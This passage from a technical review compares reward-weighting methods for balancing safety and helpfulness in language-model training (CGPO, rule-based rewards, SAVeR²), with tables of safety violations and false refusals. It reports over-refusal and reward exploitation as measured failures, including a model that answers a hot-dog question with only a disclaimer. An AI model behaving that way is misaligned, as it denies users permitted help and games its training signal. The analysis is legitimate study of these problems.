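where $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is a limit that can differ between tasks. Multiplying a source's rewards by eight leaves this factor unchanged, so the change in the KL price that comes with an ordinary penalty doesn't occur.

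The program computes a separate gradient $g_k$ for each task and adds them with fixed weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_k \rho_k\, g_k$$

CGPO's policy-gradient version subtracts each task's mean reward but doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so the weights $\rho_k$ are not the effective weights. If a helpfulness model's raw scores follow a bell curve around the reference with a standard deviation of 2.0, their calibrated standard deviation is about 0.31. If 6.7% of responses to harmful prompts break the safety constraint and the rest match their reference, the calibrated standard deviation on those prompts is 0.125. CGPO would then reduce the original 8-to-1 ratio between the two to about 2.5 to 1, and the developer would have to correct the remaining imbalance by adjusting $\rho_k$.

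Xu and colleagues tried three optimizers on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. CRPG uses policy gradients. CRRAFT trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring response that meets the constraints. CODPO applies DPO to pairs of responses, the best one that meets the constraints and the worst one that violates them. Each optimizer ran for 600 steps after a short DPO warm-up. The PPO baseline started from the same warm-up model and used the same prompts, but a single reward model trained on all the preference data scored every response. The last two columns of the table are general chat benchmarks.

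| Training | Safety violations | False refusals | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3% | 18% | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| DPO warm-up | 3% | 16% | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| DPO, full length | 2% | 17% | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| PPO | 3% | 12% | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| CGPO with CRPG | 5% | 4% | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| CGPO with CRRAFT | 2% | 12% | 43.2 | 36.8 |
| CGPO with CODPO | 1% | 24% | 18.1 | 16.8 |

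CRPG had the fewest false refusals but the most safety violations, even more than the model had before reinforcement learning. CODPO had the most false refusals and the fewest violations. Compared with PPO, each reduced one kind of error but increased the other. CRRAFT had much higher chat scores than PPO, no more false refusals, and one percentage point fewer violations. However, the published rates have only two decimal places, so a one-point difference is barely larger than the possible rounding error.

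All three CGPO runs used the same prompts, reward models and judges, but violations ranged from 1% to 5% and false refusals from 4% to 24%, a wider range than among the baselines. So the optimizer and its settings can greatly change the balance between violations and false refusals even when the reward sources stay fixed. Score scale can't be the direct cause of CODPO's many refusals, since that method uses scores only to rank responses.

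The comparison with PPO can't isolate the effect of calibration, because CGPO also added separate reward models, judges and settings for each task. The PPO run used one reward model to score everything, so the comparison isn't between normalized and unnormalized sources either. Xu and colleagues removed only the judges from CRPG in another test, but they compared the results on mathematics and coding. Without the judges, coding accuracy fell sharply after about 180 steps, much as it did under PPO.

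Another weakness of the false-refusal result is that CGPO's chat training prompts included XSTest, which Xu and colleagues also drew on to build their false-refusal test. PPO trained on the same prompts, but only CGPO had a judge that marked refusals of them as failures.

### A steeper penalty for harmful responses

Bai and colleagues used raw reward-model scores, although they suspected that penalizing bad behaviour more strongly might improve a model's worst responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested such a penalty by applying their curve to harmlessness scores. Their runs used the same starting model, two reward models and set of prompts, and differed only in how they transformed the harmlessness score. This is one of the better controlled comparisons available, but it concerns summed rewards, and every prompt came from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data.

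The variant that only doubled the slope for harmlessness scores below zero beat the plain sum on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Simply giving harmlessness more weight should have reduced helpfulness somewhat.

The plain sum may have been a weak baseline. The model trained on it had learned to exploit both rewards. When asked about hot dog toppings, it gave no suggestions, added a smiley, and said it was an AI language model and not a doctor. A model this far from a good compromise can improve on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It is less clear why a steeper penalty below zero would discourage disclaimers, which presumably earn high harmlessness scores.

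How ties are treated also affects the conclusion. The table compares the main version of the curve, which has the double slope and a logarithm above zero, with a version that has only the logarithm. The percentages are out of all harmlessness comparisons with the plain sum.

| Harmlessness | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins without ties | Wins with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double slope and logarithm | 34% | 55% | 11% | 75% | 61% |
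| Logarithm only | 16% | 82% | 2% | 88% | 57% |

The second version looks safer if ties don't count and slightly less safe if they count as half a win. It is also the version that made the model evasive. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found the evasion by reading responses, because a helpfulness comparison doesn't distinguish a refusal from a poor answer.

### Rules fitted to a reward model's scale

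Mu and colleagues started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a score for following safety rules:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". The other features combine such statements into classes like "ideal" and "unacceptable". The features depend on whether the model should refuse the request outright, refuse with sympathy or answer it, so a needless refusal also lowers the score.

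To choose the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt. For a request that calls for refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response that complied. They then minimized the average of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y^-) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y^+)\big)$$

over pairs in which the rules rank $y^+$ above $y^-$. The loss on a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

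Because the total includes the reward model's score, the fitted weights adapt to that model's scale. If the reward model scores bomb-making instructions three points above a refusal, the rules must give the refusal four points more than the instructions to put it one point ahead in total. If the reward model's scores were all eight times as large, the rules would have to give the refusal 25 points more. A developer who replaces the reward model can refit the weights on a laptop in a couple of minutes, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for accurate rankings.

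The fit corrects the ranking of responses to a safety prompt, but it doesn't set how much safety prompts count relative to ordinary ones, because the required lead is always one point. If the reward model's scores varied eight times as much, ordinary prompts would have eight times the influence, while an ideal refusal might still lead by only one point.

Mu and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives, training on helpfulness alone and adding human safety data to the reward model's training. The table gives results for their largest models, which were similar in size to GPT-4. The WildChat column uses the highest of the three classifiers' counts for the helpfulness model.

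| Training | Unsafe, human evaluation | Over-refusal, human evaluation | Unsafe, WildChat | Over-refusal, XSTest | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% | 75.9% |
| Human safety data | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 75.6% |
| Rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 74.4% |

Training with the rules made the model somewhat less safe than training with human safety data, but led to far fewer refusals. Compared with training for helpfulness alone, it removed most of the unsafe responses to WildChat prompts without increasing over-refusal on XSTest. Changing a weight alone probably would not do that, because the rules added information about which requests to refuse that the helpfulness data didn't contain. Differences in general knowledge, measured by MMLU, were small.

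The over-refusal in the human-data run also began with missing information in the data. The model from the first run refused everything, and the researchers found that the comparisons for safe requests contained too few low-ranked refusals to teach the reward model that refusing was wrong. They had to fix the data before the run shown in the table.

Their ablations, on a smaller model, changed one factor at a time. Increasing the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to those that call for an answer made the model safer but more prone to over-refusal. The formula for effective weight predicts this trade-off when a share $p_k$ rises and the scores stay the same. Increasing the share of all safety-related prompts, including those that are safe to answer, improved safety with only a slight rise in over-refusal, which fits the prediction for a source that also penalizes needless refusals.

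When the researchers dropped the helpfulness reward model on safety-related prompts and used only the rules, the language model over-refused slightly more. This setup is close to routing, since one source scores safety-related prompts and another scores the rest. The result doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because removing one of two summed rewards also changes the spread of the total reward.

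Over-refusal also fell as the size of the grader increased, while safety stayed about the same. The smallest grader judged 44% of the statements correctly on average, and the largest 94%. A developer who cuts the safety weight after seeing too many refusals might therefore be compensating for an inaccurate grader.

### Separate rewards for safety and reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering add another quality to protect, since safety training can make them worse at mathematics or code. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety, reasoning and benign prompts together, with separate reward functions for each. The reward for a response to a harmful prompt has four parts:

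$$R = R_{\text{assess}} + \alpha_1 R_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{consistent}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{useful}}$$

A language model checks whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers constructive advice. The last check addresses the problem Bai and colleagues had with bare refusals, which would otherwise get the full score.

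The weights $\alpha$ control the balance among these four qualities, not the balance between safety and reasoning. Sun and colleagues use GRPO, which cancels any factor common to all four parts, so varying $\alpha$ can't show how much weight a safety category should have. They also discard safety prompts that the model already handles well, to avoid groups with identical scores.

A one-sided form of gradient surgery protects reasoning. If the safety gradient $g_s$ points partly against the reasoning gradient $g_r$, the method removes the conflicting part of $g_s$, leaving $\tilde g_s$. It doesn't change $g_r$, so reasoning updates can still harm safety.

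Scale matters here despite the projection. Suppose $g_s$ has length 1, the angle between the two gradients is 120 degrees, and the program adds $\tilde g_s$ and $g_r$ with equal weights. For a small step, the improvement in safety is proportional to

$$g_s \cdot (\tilde g_s + g_r) = 0.75 - 0.5\,\|g_r\|$$

which is 0.25 if the reasoning gradient has length 1 and −0.25 if it has length 2. Doubling the reasoning gradient turns progress on safety into a loss, although $\tilde g_s$ itself hasn't changed.

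Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal than earlier methods on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, without a loss of general reasoning ability. Their full method also trains the model on safety reasoning with supervision and selects prompts by difficulty, so these gains can't be attributed to the reward weights or the projection alone.

### How closely the comparisons isolate scale

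To isolate the effect of normalization, a researcher would train twice on the same prompts with the same routed reward sources, change only how the scores are rescaled, and report harmful compliance, over-refusal and quality for both runs. None of the experiments above meets all of these conditions, and the table ranks them by how close they come.

| Comparison | What changed | What it leaves open |
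|---|---|---|
| Maura-Rivero and colleagues, double slope | The transformation of one reward | Summed rewards, no separate over-refusal rate |
| Mu and colleagues, proportion of refusal prompts | The mix of prompts | Changes prompt shares, not score scale |
| Mu and colleagues, rules without the reward model | One of two summed rewards | Changes the information and the spread together |
| Bai and colleagues, more helpfulness prompts | The mix of prompts | One reward model, no controlled comparison of refusal rates |
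| Xu and colleagues, CGPO against PPO | Reward models, calibration, judges and settings | Which change had which effect |
| Sun and colleagues, full method | Rewards, data selection, supervised training and gradients | Which change had which effect |

Wang and colleagues' test of transformed rewards is comparable to the one in the first row, since it also kept the reward models fixed and changed how their scores were combined. It has the advantage of a baseline with tuned weights, but it also used summed rewards.

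For routed sources, the second row is more informative than its rank suggests, because its measurements of unsafe content and over-refusal support the prompt-share part of the formula for effective weight. The other part, that a wider spread of scores moves the balance in the same way, rests on the derivation and on gradient measurements from other tasks.
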